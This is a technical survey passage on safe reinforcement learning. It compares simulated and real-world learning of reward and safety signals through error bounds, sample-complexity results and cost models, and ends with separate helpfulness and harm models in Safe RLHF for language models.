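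The required fine grows as accidents become rarer. If the slow route led to a collision once in 100,000 trips, the fine would have to exceed 200,000. One collision would then outweigh tens of thousands of ordinary rewards, which can make the critic's estimates very unstable. A robot that hasn't yet had a collision would also learn nothing from the fine.

A single signal is harder to justify when the operator accepts some risk. At a fine of about 89, the fast and slow routes are equally good, and so is every mixture of the two. The combined signal therefore gives the robot no reason to choose the one-in-three mixture that meets the 2% limit. The Lagrangian methods also came close to the same limit in all 18 Safety Gym environments, whereas a designer using fixed fines might have needed a different fine for each.

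The recent experiments don't settle whether reward and safety should be learned separately. SafeDojo's fixed weight did almost as well as its adaptive one, but this was tested on a single task, and the contact predictor was still separate from the success classifier. Freitag and colleagues got good results from a combined reward, but only by training on the task part of it first, which they could do because they had kept the task and safety parts separate.

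This suggests recording reward and cost separately and combining them only when the policy update needs a single number. Separate records add little overhead, and they let an engineer change the penalty, tighten the limit or replace the task reward and still reuse what the agent learned from its earlier accidents. If the agent had stored only the combined number, the engineer couldn't tell a low reward from a collision, and the agent might have to repeat those accidents under the new settings.

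## How accurate the reward estimates are under each arrangement

An agent's reward estimates can be wrong for four reasons, even when reward is recorded separately. A simulator can misrepresent the task, a real system may provide too few episodes, a filter can keep the agent from seeing what some actions earn, and a fallback policy can make it unclear which action earned a reward. Learning the reward on the real system removes only the simulator's direct influence and makes the other errors harder to avoid.

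### Simulator bias

Suppose the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the return is then at most 10. The simulation lemma, which bounds the error in a policy's simulated cost, works for its return too. If the simulator puts 1% of the probability on the wrong next states at every step, the error in the return is at most

$$\frac{0.9 \cdot 0.01}{(1-0.9)^2} = 0.9 .$$

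With a discount factor of 0.99, the return is at most 100 and the bound is 99, which tells an engineer almost nothing.

Part of the problem is the bound itself. As Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out, the usual proof lets the simulator misplace another 1% of the probability at every step without end. After 200 steps it would have misplaced 200%, which is impossible. Lobel and Parr instead track how far the simulated and real distributions over states still overlap, which is at least $0.99^t$ after $t$ steps. If $\varepsilon$ is the one-step error and the simulator has the right reward function, their bound is

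$$\bigl|J - \hat J\bigr| \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)} .$$

This gives 0.83 instead of 0.9 for the shorter horizon, and 49.7 instead of 99 for the longer one. Tightening the bound further requires knowing more about the simulator, because Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches it. In one environment, the agent stays in a state with a reward of 1 at every step. In the other, it has a small chance at each step of dropping permanently into a state with no reward. The robot that skids into a hazard and stays there is the same case with costs in place of rewards.

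In the worst case, an error of 1% per step can halve the return on a long task, but most errors do less damage because they don't trap the agent permanently. Running more simulated episodes, even a million, makes the estimate of the simulated return more precise but doesn't reduce the bias.

The simulator's reward function can also be wrong. If it is off by up to 0.05 per step, the usual bound grows by $0.05/(1-\gamma)$, which is 0.5 for the shorter horizon and 5 for the longer one. Some simulators can't compute a sensible reward at all, such as one without ink when the task is to wipe ink off a whiteboard, so the error can't be assumed to be small.

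An agent that picks the best policy in the simulator can lose up to twice the bound, or 1.65 out of 10 when the discount factor is 0.9. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites Lobel and Parr's result as a reason to change how engineers train simulators, since better analysis alone will not shrink the gap.

Testing a policy on real data before deployment may not catch this bias either. Dejavu, the method in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, checks only the candidate policy's cost, so a candidate can pass the test and still earn less reward than the policy it replaces.

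### Sampling error

Real episodes don't have the simulator's bias, but there are usually few of them. Hoeffding's inequality limits the error of an average of $n$ independent values that lie in a known range. For returns between 0 and 10, the average of $n$ episodes is, with 95% probability, within

$$10\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2n}}$$

of the policy's true expected return. For 100 episodes this comes to about 1.36. Matching the simulator's 0.9 takes about 228 episodes, and matching Lobel and Parr's 0.83 takes 271. On a short task with a fairly good simulator, then, the simulator can offer a better guarantee than 100 real episodes.

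On a long task, the comparison reverses. With a discount factor of 0.99, 100 real episodes give an error of at most 13.6 out of 100, and eight are enough to match 49.7. Each episode has to run about ten times as long to collect the same share of its discounted return, so the episodes require more interaction than their number suggests. Real rewards are still most useful on long tasks, because small errors in a model's dynamics have time to add up and the real system has no such errors.

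Hoeffding's inequality also allows for the worst case, in which every return is either 0 or 10. If returns instead have a standard deviation of 1, the average of 100 episodes will usually be within 0.2 of the true mean. The engineer can estimate that standard deviation from the same episodes, but can't determine $\varepsilon$ from the simulator alone.

The bound of 1.36 holds for a single policy chosen before anyone looks at the data. A learning agent compares many policies, and the one that looks best has probably been lucky. The bound rises to 2.30 if it must cover 1,000 policies at once, with 100 episodes for each, which makes real learning look worse. Luck also affects simulated estimates, but an engineer can run more simulated episodes until it hardly matters.

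### Rewards that a filter hides

More episodes improve the reward estimates only for actions that the delivery robot takes. If a filter blocks the fast route, the robot learns nothing more about that route's reward.

The robot also cannot learn from its records that the filter is too cautious. Suppose two cities differ only in the fast route, which leads to a collision on 5% of trips in one city and 0.1% in the other. A robot confined to the slow route would collect the same kind of records in both cities, so it could not use them to work out which city it was in.

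The missing rewards do no harm in one case, when the filter is perfect. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* considers such a filter, which changes an action only if the action could take the agent out of the states from which it can stay safe forever. No policy that is always safe would use the blocked actions, so their rewards don't matter. If an agent learns the best policy with this filter running and keeps the filter at deployment, it earns as much as the best policy that is always safe.

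The theorem is a strong argument for learning safety and reward separately, but it applies to hard constraints, which require the probability of failure to be zero. A perfect filter for the delivery robot would block both original routes, because each sometimes leads to a collision. The robot would be left with the collision-free route, which has a reward of 4, even though the 2% limit allows a policy with a reward of 7.33. The theorem therefore doesn't show that filtering avoids a loss of reward when the operator accepts some risk.

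In the paper's experiments, a simulated car with a learned, imperfect filter earned at least as much reward as one without a filter on both tasks. In one task, circling as fast as possible inside a square wall, the stricter of the two filters also sped up learning, probably by preventing attempts that would have ended at the wall. However, the filters learned in the same simulation where the car then practised, so no sim-to-real gap could make them overcautious.

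A model fitted to narrow data can also look accurate but predict poorly in new conditions. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models of simulated quadrotors fitted to flights by an already trained policy, with small random changes to its commands. On new flights by that policy, the predictions stayed within their error margins about 95% of the time, as intended. On flights by newly trained policies that had to follow a three-dimensional path, the median rate was 31%.

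The original policy nearly always gave the same command in the same state, so the fit could not separate a motor's effect from the state's. The model even got the direction of one motor's effect wrong. Making the random changes to commands about ten times larger, along with two smaller fixes to the procedure, raised the medians for the quadrotors to between 88% and 96%. These are errors in the dynamics, but they carry over into any return calculated from the model. A cautious filter tends to prevent such large random changes.

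SOOPER is a partial exception to the argument about the two cities. Wendl and colleagues assume that the dynamics are smooth, so data on permitted actions also reduce uncertainty about similar actions that the agent is not yet allowed to take. The rule can then permit more actions. This should work for a slightly faster turn on a familiar street, but it is less likely to work for a street the robot has never entered.

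### Which action gets the credit

When a filter changes an action, the learner could credit the reward to either the proposed action or the one taken. For example, if a policy proposes steering a car by 30 degrees and the filter allows only 20, the learner could record the reward for 30 degrees or for 20.

Recovery RL assigns the reward to the proposed action, even if the filter replaced it. The critic then estimates the reward for proposing a 30-degree turn while the filter is running, rather than the reward for actually making that turn. This is the estimate the task policy needs. *FAITH* uses the same rule. According to *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), algorithms that learn only from their current policy's actions have to record the proposed action. Algorithms that can learn from other policies' actions may record the safe action instead, as if an expert had chosen it.

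When rewards are credited to the agent's proposed actions, the estimates hold only for the filter that was running at the time. The agent may come to depend on the filter and perform badly without it. The estimates can also go out of date if the filter changes, as it can in the method of Thananjeyan and colleagues, who keep training their fallback policy during the task. The theorem about perfect filters avoids this second problem because it covers only filters that never change.

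Cai and colleagues assign the reward to the executed action. Their critic gets accurate data about 20-degree turns but no data from live interaction about 30-degree turns, and the policy update still uses its estimates for those. In the Koopman experiments, training the critic on executed actions left one of ten runs unable to learn. It also made training about six times slower, because the filter had to correct every future action that the critic evaluated.

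SOOPER largely avoids the problem of assigning credit for reward. It records the executed action and uses it to fit the dynamics model, which only has to learn that action's effects. Credit assignment becomes a problem only in the imagined episodes, which can end with a pessimistic estimate of the reward the prior policy would obtain.

That estimate is deliberately too low, which can change a decision. If the prior would earn 40 but the estimate is 30, a permitted route worth 35 looks better than letting the prior take over. The bias shrinks as real data narrow the range of plausible dynamics. Some earlier methods leave the engineer to set this final reward, so more data would not correct a bad choice.

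Human interventions raise the same question. Suppose a robot arm is about to drop a cup, and a person steps in before the arm resumes the job. Assigning the final outcome to every step would reward the arm's earlier mistake if the job succeeds and penalize the person's corrections if it fails. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs from Sparse Episode Outcomes* (2026) therefore applies the outcome only to what the policy does after the intervention, and has the policy imitate the person's corrections. This removes an obvious source of bias but applies the outcome to fewer steps.

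### Accurate estimates that teach nothing

Even a correct reward estimate can be useless for improving the policy. If turns are limited to 20 degrees, proposals of 25, 30 and 40 degrees all produce the same turn and the same reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. They prove that a perfect critic gives all such proposals the same value, so a policy that proposes 40 degrees gets no gradient toward a smaller turn. A slightly inaccurate critic may work better because its errors can create a gradient for the policy to follow.

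This can prevent the agent from learning at all, as happened in 4 of 10 runs of the Koopman experiments on balancing a pole on a cart. The return stayed between 8 and 32 in those runs, compared with about 136 in the others. In one failed run, the filter turned 55% of the possible proposals into a single action, and the critic's values differed by less than 0.001 across the whole range of actions, compared with 1.14 in a successful run.

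A penalty on the size of the correction solved the problem. Write $a$ for the proposed action, $a^{\text{safe}}$ for the executed one and $\Delta$ for half the width of the action range. The method subtracts

$$w\left(\frac{a - a^{\text{safe}}}{\Delta}\right)^{2}$$

from the reward that the critic learns. If the car can steer up to 40 degrees either way and $w = 0.3$, a proposal of 25 degrees costs 0.005 and a proposal of 40 costs 0.075. The policy now has a reason to turn less. All four failed runs recovered with this weight, and the agent's average return of 136 was close to the 137 that an agent without any safety method earned on the basic version of the task.

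The penalty deliberately makes the reward estimate inaccurate, so it can also hurt performance. With one of the two algorithms that Markgraf and colleagues tested, the penalty clearly helped on two balancing tasks but slightly reduced the return on a navigation task, where the shortest route passes close to obstacles. On one of the balancing tasks, too large a penalty weight could make performance much worse.

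Markgraf and colleagues also tried building the filter into the policy, so that the critic evaluates only safe actions. The best versions matched or beat the penalised agents when the policy was deterministic, but needed 3 to 12 times as much computation. Without extra corrections, this approach also has aliasing, because changing the proposal from 40 to 30 degrees still doesn't change the turn.

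The choice of which action to credit seems to matter much more in some experiments than in others. Recovery RL rarely completed its block task when it credited the wrong action. But in one comparison in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), four ways of recording corrected actions produced scores between −0.10 and −0.08, a difference well within the spread of the results.

*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) argues more broadly that abrupt switches to a fallback policy bias the critic's estimates, and proposes blending the two policies gradually. The argument may well be right, but failed runs and low scores are only indirect evidence of bias, because they don't measure how far the critic's predictions were from the returns the agent later earned.

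### When a wrong reward changes the decision

An error in the reward estimate does no harm if the agent would have made the same choice anyway. Suppose the simulator has the right collision rates for the delivery robot and values the fast route at 10, when it really pays 5. The robot takes the fast route one time in three and earns

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 5 + \tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 6 = 5.67$$

per trip. It would earn 6 by always taking the slow route. The robot also has collisions on 2% of its trips instead of 0.5%, so it takes four times the risk in order to earn less. No safety check would object, because 2% is within the limit.

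The opposite mistake, estimating the fast route's reward at 5 when it is really 10, is worse and loses 1.33 per trip. Either mistake loses a third of the true difference in reward between the two routes, because the safety limit lets the robot use the fast route on only a third of its trips.

A robot that learns its reward on real streets can correct the overestimate, whereas one that learns only in the simulator would keep making it. Suppose the first robot starts with the one-in-three policy, and rewards on each route have a standard deviation of 3. After 162 trips, about 54 of them on the fast route, the standard error of the difference between the routes is 0.5, which is half the true difference. The robot's estimates have probably begun to show that the fast route is worse. By then it will have had, on average, about three collisions and given up 54 units of reward.

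An overcautious filter that blocked the fast route would happen to produce the best policy here. But the robot would behave the same way if the reward for the fast route were 10, and it would have no data to distinguish the two cases.

### The four arrangements compared

In the split arrangement, the simulator is not used to estimate rewards, but it still affects which rewards the robot observes. If the simulator exaggerates a danger, the filter blocks the actions that seem to risk it, and the robot never observes their rewards. In the reverse arrangement, a critic trained in a simulator without a filter estimates rewards as if the robot will carry out every proposed action, but a filter learned on the real system may replace some of those actions. Running the same filter in the simulator would correct this mismatch, but the critic would have to be retrained whenever the filter changed.

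| Arrangement | Simulator bias | Sampling error | Hidden rewards | Credit for replaced actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both in simulation | Present, and potentially severe on long tasks | Small, because episodes are cheap | Small if the agent may try unsafe actions in the simulator | A problem if a filter acts during training or only at deployment |
| Split arrangement | Absent from the rewards, but present in the filter | Large when real episodes are few | Large if the simulator exaggerates the danger | A problem whenever the filter or fallback acts |
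| Both in reality | Absent | Large when real episodes are few | Depends on how cautiously the agent explores | A problem only with a filter or fallback |
| Reverse arrangement | Present, and potentially severe on long tasks | Small, because episodes are cheap | Small in the simulator | A problem if the real filter was absent from reward training |

A direct comparison would require training all four arrangements on the same task and checking each critic's predictions against the returns the robot then earned. Hu and colleagues' tests of SLAC provide a partial comparison, covering three of the four arrangements on one real robot. But they compared success rates, not the accuracy of reward estimates, and they didn't test the reverse arrangement. Research on inferring constraints from experts doesn't provide the missing comparison either, because it usually takes the reward as given.

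## What each arrangement costs in samples, violations and money

Real episodes give rewards without simulator bias, but the operator pays for each episode and for any accident in it. Theorists have worked out how many episodes an agent needs, usually for the worst case in problems with $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps. If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1 and there is no constraint, getting within $\varepsilon$ of the best return takes about

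$$\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes, leaving out constants and logarithms. The agent has to learn about every action in every state, which gives the factor $SA$. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of episodes, as it does when estimating any average.

### Why a strict limit needs more episodes

A cost limit does not have to make learning harder. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, prove that the same formula holds for a CMDP if the final policy may exceed the limit by up to $\varepsilon$. If the final policy has to respect the limit exactly, their algorithm needs about

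$$\frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}$$

episodes, where $\zeta$ is the slack of the safest policy, its distance below the limit.

The extra factor comes from a safety margin. Cost estimates are never exact, so the algorithm aims for a limit that is lower by some margin $\Delta$. One way to meet this lower limit is to take the best policy and replace it with the safest one in a fraction $\Delta/\zeta$ of episodes. Each replacement loses at most $H$ of return, so the average loss is at most $\Delta H/\zeta$. Keeping this loss to $\varepsilon/2$ requires a margin of $\Delta = \varepsilon\zeta/(2H)$. The cost estimates then have to be accurate to within $\Delta$ instead of $\varepsilon$, and substituting $\Delta$ into the formula for the unconstrained problem gives

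$$\frac{SAH^3}{\Delta^2} = \frac{4\,SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}.$$

Up to constant factors, a strict limit multiplies the number of episodes needed by $(H/\zeta)^2$, where $\zeta$ is the slack. The highest possible cost of an episode is also $H$, so a slack of half that maximum means four times as many episodes, and a slack of a tenth means 100 times as many.

For the delivery robot, lowering the limit by one percentage point reduces reward by 0.89 per trip. An operator willing to give up 0.1 per trip can lower the limit from 2% to 1.89%, so the estimate of the collision rate has to be accurate to within 0.11 points. Estimating a 2% rate that precisely, at two standard errors, takes about 62,000 trips. If the operator would tolerate a rate of 2.5%, the margin is 0.5 points and about 3,100 trips are enough.

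*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) had already proved that no algorithm can avoid the extra samples in the worst case. Its learner has access to a "simulator", which *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines as a source of samples from the true transition probabilities for any state and action the learner asks about. Such a simulator has no sim-to-real gap, so we can conclude little from these theorems about the simulators that engineers build. The $1/\zeta^2$ factor also appears in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025), which measures reward and cost as long-run averages.

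Liu and colleagues' strict guarantee covers only the policy the algorithm returns. That policy chooses at random among all the policies the algorithm tried, so later ones that stayed below the limit can offset early ones that broke it. If the training took place on a real robot, any collisions caused by the early policies would still have happened.

### Exploring once for every later task

An operator who expects many tasks can spread the cost of exploration across them. Miryoosefi and Jin (2021), in *A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, separate learning how the world works from learning what to do in it:

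1. The agent explores without a reward. It seeks out actions and states it has rarely tried, and estimates the transition probabilities.
2. Once it has a reward and constraints, it gives each signal a weight and computes the best policy for the weighted sum.
3. It runs this policy for one episode, compares the totals with their targets, and adjusts the weights to correct any shortfall.
4. It repeats the last two steps about $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ times and returns a random mixture of the policies.

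(To maximise reward, the method treats a minimum return as one more constraint and searches for the highest one it can meet.)

Exploration takes about $dH^4SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes for $d$ signals, if $d$ is no larger than $S$. With two signals, 20 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, that is 16,000 times the $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes needed for each later task, ignoring constants and logarithms.

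However, if the reward is known in advance, the best earlier method that Miryoosefi and Jin list learns a single task with $H$ times fewer episodes than reward-free exploration. Exploring without a reward would then save episodes only after roughly $H$ tasks, or ten in this example. This estimate is rough because both figures are upper bounds.

The theorem also assumes that exploration and the later tasks share the same dynamics, and it places no safety limit on exploration. These assumptions fit a laboratory with the real robot and padded walls, but not an ordinary simulator, whose dynamics may be wrong.

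### Safe exploration from a known baseline

An agent that explores on the real system needs some prior knowledge to do so safely. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) studies an agent that starts with none and so can't avoid all violations. The paper measures total violation by adding up the amount by which cost exceeds a threshold at each step, without letting safe steps cancel unsafe ones. In the worst case, this total grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{ST}$ over $T$ steps, where $S$ is the number of states. Running four times as long doubles this minimum total but halves the average per step. If every unsafe state exceeds the threshold by a clear margin, the agent can recognise unsafe states sooner, and the total stays below a fixed bound however long it runs.

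An agent that starts with a known safe policy can explore so that, with high probability, every policy it runs has an expected cost within the limit. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) gives the agent a baseline policy whose expected cost is at least $\kappa$ below the limit. The agent runs the baseline until it can predict that policy's cost well. It then considers every policy whose estimated cost plus uncertainty is within the limit, and runs the one it is most uncertain about.

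Huang and colleagues scale the total reward and the total cost of an episode to at most 1. If the later task has no constraint of its own, exploration takes about

$$\frac{HS^2A}{\zeta^2}\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{1}{\kappa^2}\right)$$

episodes, compared with $HS^2A/\varepsilon^2$ without any safety requirement. The title's claim is correct for the number of states, actions and steps, and for the dependence on $\varepsilon$. But a slack of 0.1 makes the $1/\zeta^2$ factor 100, which is a lot to call "nearly no" addition. If later tasks bring new constraints with the same slack, the term with $\varepsilon$ grows by another factor of 100.

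The delivery robot learns about the fast route more slowly when the limit leaves less slack. Under a 2% limit, it can take that route on a third of its trips, so it needs three times as many trips to learn about it as it would without a limit. Under a 0.55% limit, it could take the fast route on only one trip in 90.

In the split arrangement, the baseline could come from the simulator, but the theorem requires it to be safe on the real system. Checking this can take fairly few trips. If the robot completes 300 trips without a collision, the operator can be 95% confident that its collision rate is below 1%, which gives a $\kappa$ of one percentage point under a 2% limit.

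### What an imperfect simulator can save

In the worst case, a nearly correct simulator doesn't reduce the need for real data, as Qu, Shi and colleagues (2024) prove in *Hybrid Transfer Reinforcement Learning*. Even with data from an environment whose transition probabilities differ only slightly from the real ones, an agent may still need on the order of $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ real samples, as many as without those data, because it doesn't know where the differences are. For episodes of 100 steps and an error of $\varepsilon = 1/48$, the result applies once the permitted difference in probabilities reaches 0.01%.

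If engineers know that every error in the simulator is at least some minimum size, the agent can look for the faulty parts and rely on the simulator elsewhere. Qu and colleagues prove that their algorithm for this case never needs more real samples than the best methods without a simulator, up to constant and logarithmic factors, and often needs fewer. A simulator with large errors only on wet pavement may therefore be more useful than one with small errors everywhere.

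An agent can also use a simulator to learn how to explore. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2024) describes a method that transfers a set of exploratory policies instead of a finished policy. For problems whose dynamics have a simple linear structure, this method can succeed with a manageable number of real samples where direct transfer fails, and it can need exponentially fewer than learning without a simulator. This is consistent with the worst-case result, which concerns a different class of problems. But exploratory policies would lead a real robot into unfamiliar situations, so it would also need a safety filter.

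Hemo, Sefi and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates*, use a biased simulator only to reduce noise. Let $X$ be a quantity measured on the real system and $Y$ the simulator's prediction for the same states and actions. The method replaces $X$ with

$$X - \lambda\,\bigl(Y - \mathbb{E}[Y]\bigr),$$

and estimates $\mathbb{E}[Y]$ from a large number of simulated samples, reweighted to match how often each situation occurs in reality. The subtracted term averages zero, so the simulator's bias cancels out. If $X$ and $Y$ have a correlation of $\rho$, the best $\lambda$ leaves a fraction $1-\rho^2$ of the variance, or 19% for a correlation of 0.9.

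The saving in real data is smaller than this suggests. A simulator can reduce the noise due to which situations are in the data, but not the noise due to random outcomes in those situations, because simulated outcomes vary independently of real ones. If each source contributes half the variance, a correlation of 0.9 leaves $0.5 + 0.5 \cdot 0.19$, or about 60%, of the variance, so the agent needs about 40% fewer real samples for the same precision.

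With the best $\lambda$, a poor simulator does not harm the estimate if the reweighting is correct. On benchmark robot tasks, the method matched or beat training that mixed simulated and real data without reweighting. It requires the simulator to have the right reward function, so it would not help with SLAC's whiteboard task. Dejavu's safety test, from *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, likewise needs more real data when the simulator is poor, but its guarantee still holds.

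Sometimes more real data aren't worth collecting. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) considers vending machines stocked according to a simulator fitted to past sales. If demand has not changed since the fit, no strategy for collecting data beats the simulator's best policy. If demand has changed, the machines' ordinary records may not reveal it, because when a machine sells out, they don't show whether a larger order would have sold too.

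In the simulations, when stocking mistakes were cheap, no strategy improved on the original policy by more than a few percent. When mistakes were expensive and demand had shifted at many machines, trying other orders on a sample of machines usually worked best.

### What the theorems leave out

Most of these theorems cover problems small enough to list every state in a table, or problems with a linear structure. A robot arm with seven joints and 100 positions per joint has $10^{14}$ states, so a bound proportional to $S$ is useless for it. Neural networks can generalise between similar states, but these proofs don't cover neural networks.

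The split arrangement needs bounds that both allow for simulator errors and include a cost limit, but neither group of results does both. Qu and colleagues and Hemo and colleagues allow for simulator errors, while Liu, Vaswani, Huang and their colleagues include a cost limit. The bounds also count an episode that ends in a collision the same as any other, although such episodes may be by far the most expensive for the operator.

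### A cost model with illustrative numbers

Let $B$ be the cost of building the simulator. The agent runs $n_s$ simulated episodes at a price of $k_s$ each and $n_r$ real ones at $k_r$ each. A share $p$ of the real episodes end in a collision, which costs $L$. The total is

$$C = B + n_s k_s + n_r\,(k_r + pL).$$

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A real episode costs \$2, a simulated one 0.1 cent and a collision \$1,000. An agent that learns everything on the real system needs 10,000 episodes and collides in 10% of them. If it learns safety in simulation and reward on the real system, it needs 3,000 real episodes and collides in 2% of them. If it learns reward in simulation and safety on the real system, it also needs 3,000 real episodes but collides in 10% of them, because it has to discover the hazards there.

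| Arrangement | Simulated episodes | Real episodes | Collisions | Total before building the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both in simulation | 5,000,000 | 0 | 0 | \$5,000 |
| Split arrangement | 5,000,000 | 3,000 | 60 | \$71,000 |
| Reverse arrangement | 5,000,000 | 3,000 | 300 | \$311,000 |
| Both in reality | 0 | 10,000 | 1,000 | \$1,020,000 |

Collisions make up 98% of the cost of learning everything in reality. The split is cheaper if the simulator costs less than \$949,000 to build. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that configuring a faithful simulator can take an engineer months or years, but that budget would cover four years of work at \$200,000 a year. SLAC's coarse scenes, by contrast, took under 20 minutes each.

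This comparison assumes that the split needs 3,000 real episodes instead of 10,000, but a simulator may not reduce the need for real data at all. If the split also needed 10,000 real episodes but kept its 2% collision rate, it would cost \$225,000 and still save \$795,000.

The table covers only costs up to deployment, so learning both signals in simulation looks cheapest. If wrong simulated rewards reduce net earnings by 50 cents per trip, the split recovers its extra \$66,000 after 132,000 trips. A fleet of 1,000 robots making ten trips a day would complete that many in about two weeks.

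### When the ranking changes

**Cheap failures.** With the other numbers fixed, the most that a simulator can cost before the split loses its advantage over learning everything in reality is

$$B = 9{,}000 + 940\,L .$$

If a collision costs \$10, this comes to only \$18,400. A \$100,000 simulator pays for itself only if a collision costs more than about \$97. An expensive simulator would probably waste money when failures are as harmless as the surgical robot's collisions with plastic obstacles in the Recovery RL tests.

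If the simulator misses many hazards, the agent might need 8,000 real episodes and collide in 8% of them. The split would then cost \$661,000, and the simulator would be worth at most \$359,000. A simulator that exaggerates hazards causes losses later. If a permanently overcautious filter loses 50 cents per trip, the same fleet of 1,000 robots would lose the full \$949,000 in about 190 days, even if the simulator were free.

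If there are many tasks, the operator builds the simulator and trains for safety in it only once, and each further task costs only the \$66,000 of real learning. Yang and colleagues make the same argument for SaGui's guide. In the example with \$10 collisions, each task saves \$23,400 in real learning, so a \$100,000 simulator pays for itself with the fifth task.

This comparison assumes that the agent without a simulator starts from scratch on each task, but it could reuse its safety critic too. If its later tasks also needed only 3,000 episodes with 2% collisions, the split's advantage would stay at \$949,000 minus the cost of the simulator, however many tasks followed. Sharing one safety phase therefore adds to the split's advantage only if safety learning transfers between tasks better from simulation than from reality, or if the agent without a simulator doesn't reuse its critic.

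An arrangement with a low average cost can still ruin the operator. If the operator has \$50,000 to pay for collisions, the split's 60 expected collisions will probably bankrupt it before training ends, even though the split looks inexpensive in the table. Parikh and colleagues warn that exploring without a budget can leave the operator in a state it cannot recover from. They suggest limiting the predicted loss and trying new actions only on a sample of units for a fixed period.

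When a collision could kill someone, the operator can limit the expected number of collisions and minimise the money spent within that limit, much as a CMDP maximises reward under a constraint. Choosing a value for $L$ doesn't settle how many collisions are acceptable. A limit of one expected collision would allow 50 real episodes at the split's 2% collision rate, and ten at 10%. To run all 3,000 episodes within that limit, the agent would need a collision rate below 0.034% from the start.

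## Separate reward and safety signals in language models

A harmful reply that a chatbot writes during training does no damage if only its trainers read it. Developers can therefore collect many harmful replies without building a simulator, and can ask people directly how good or bad each reply is.

A language model is a policy whose state is the conversation so far and whose action is its reply. The standard way to train it on human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict which reply they prefer. The language model then learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

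In ordinary RLHF, raters give a single preference that reflects both usefulness and harm. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed reply follows the request more closely, but a refusal is safer. Raters who weigh usefulness and harm differently will disagree, and the reward model learns an unplanned compromise between their judgments.

### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) asked raters about helpfulness and harm separately, using a scheme from an earlier dataset, *BeaverTails* (2023). Paid raters first marked each reply as safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They then compared replies to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

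The helpfulness comparisons train a reward model $R$, which assumes that

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(y_1) - R(y_2))}} .$$

A reply that scores one point higher than another wins 73% of comparisons, and one that scores two points higher wins 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every score would not change these rates. Differences are enough to rank replies, but a cost limit needs a fixed zero. The cost model $C$ therefore learns from the safety labels as well as the harmlessness comparisons. The labels push the cost of unsafe replies above zero and the cost of safe ones below it.

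The language model then trains on both signals with a Lagrangian method, which limits the average cost of its replies. Dai and colleagues would have preferred to require every reply to be safe, but reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they limited the average instead.

Limiting the average cost protects less against harm here than it did for the delivery robot. A trip without a collision has a cost of zero, but a very safe reply has a negative cost, which can offset the cost of a harmful reply. Nine replies with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of 10 average −0.8, so a model could meet a limit of zero while giving a harmful reply one time in ten.

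Dai and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca-7B, a small language model, in three rounds. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the model to find prompts that still produced harmful replies. The share of harmful replies on the evaluation prompts fell from 53% to 2.5%. Human judges also found the final model more helpful. Its Elo score rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, which on the usual Elo scale means beating the original model in about 89% and 80% of comparisons, respectively.

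They also tried seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one quality but worsened the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjustable one. This is better evidence for adjusting the weight than SafeDojo's test on a single robot task, though it comes from one small model.

Safe RLHF separates what people count as helpful from what they count as harmful, but it trains the model on both signals in the same run, so it does not separate safety learning from reward learning.

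### How well the preference models predict human judgements

Researchers can check these reward estimates against human comparisons that they kept out of training. Dai and colleagues report the following accuracies, where guessing would score 50% on the rankings:

| Test | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Trained on all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model: which reply is more helpful | 78.1% | 75.7% | 77.3% | 74.0% |
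| Cost model: which reply is more harmful | 74.5% | 76.1% | 74.2% | 70.4% |
| Cost model: whether a reply is safe | 95.6% | 84.5% | 85.9% | 85.8% |

The last column pools data from the three rounds, but still uses separate models for reward and cost.

These figures look modest until one considers how often people disagree with each other. Raters agreed on 69.0% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.5% of safety comparisons. When they gave one overall preference instead, they agreed on 61.7%. Suppose that each rater picks the truly better reply with probability $q$, independently of the others. Two raters then agree with probability

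$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 ,$$

so an agreement of 69.0% implies that $q$ is about 0.81. Even a perfect reward model would match a single rater's helpfulness judgements only 81% of the time. The corresponding ceilings are 79% for safety and 74% for the overall preference.

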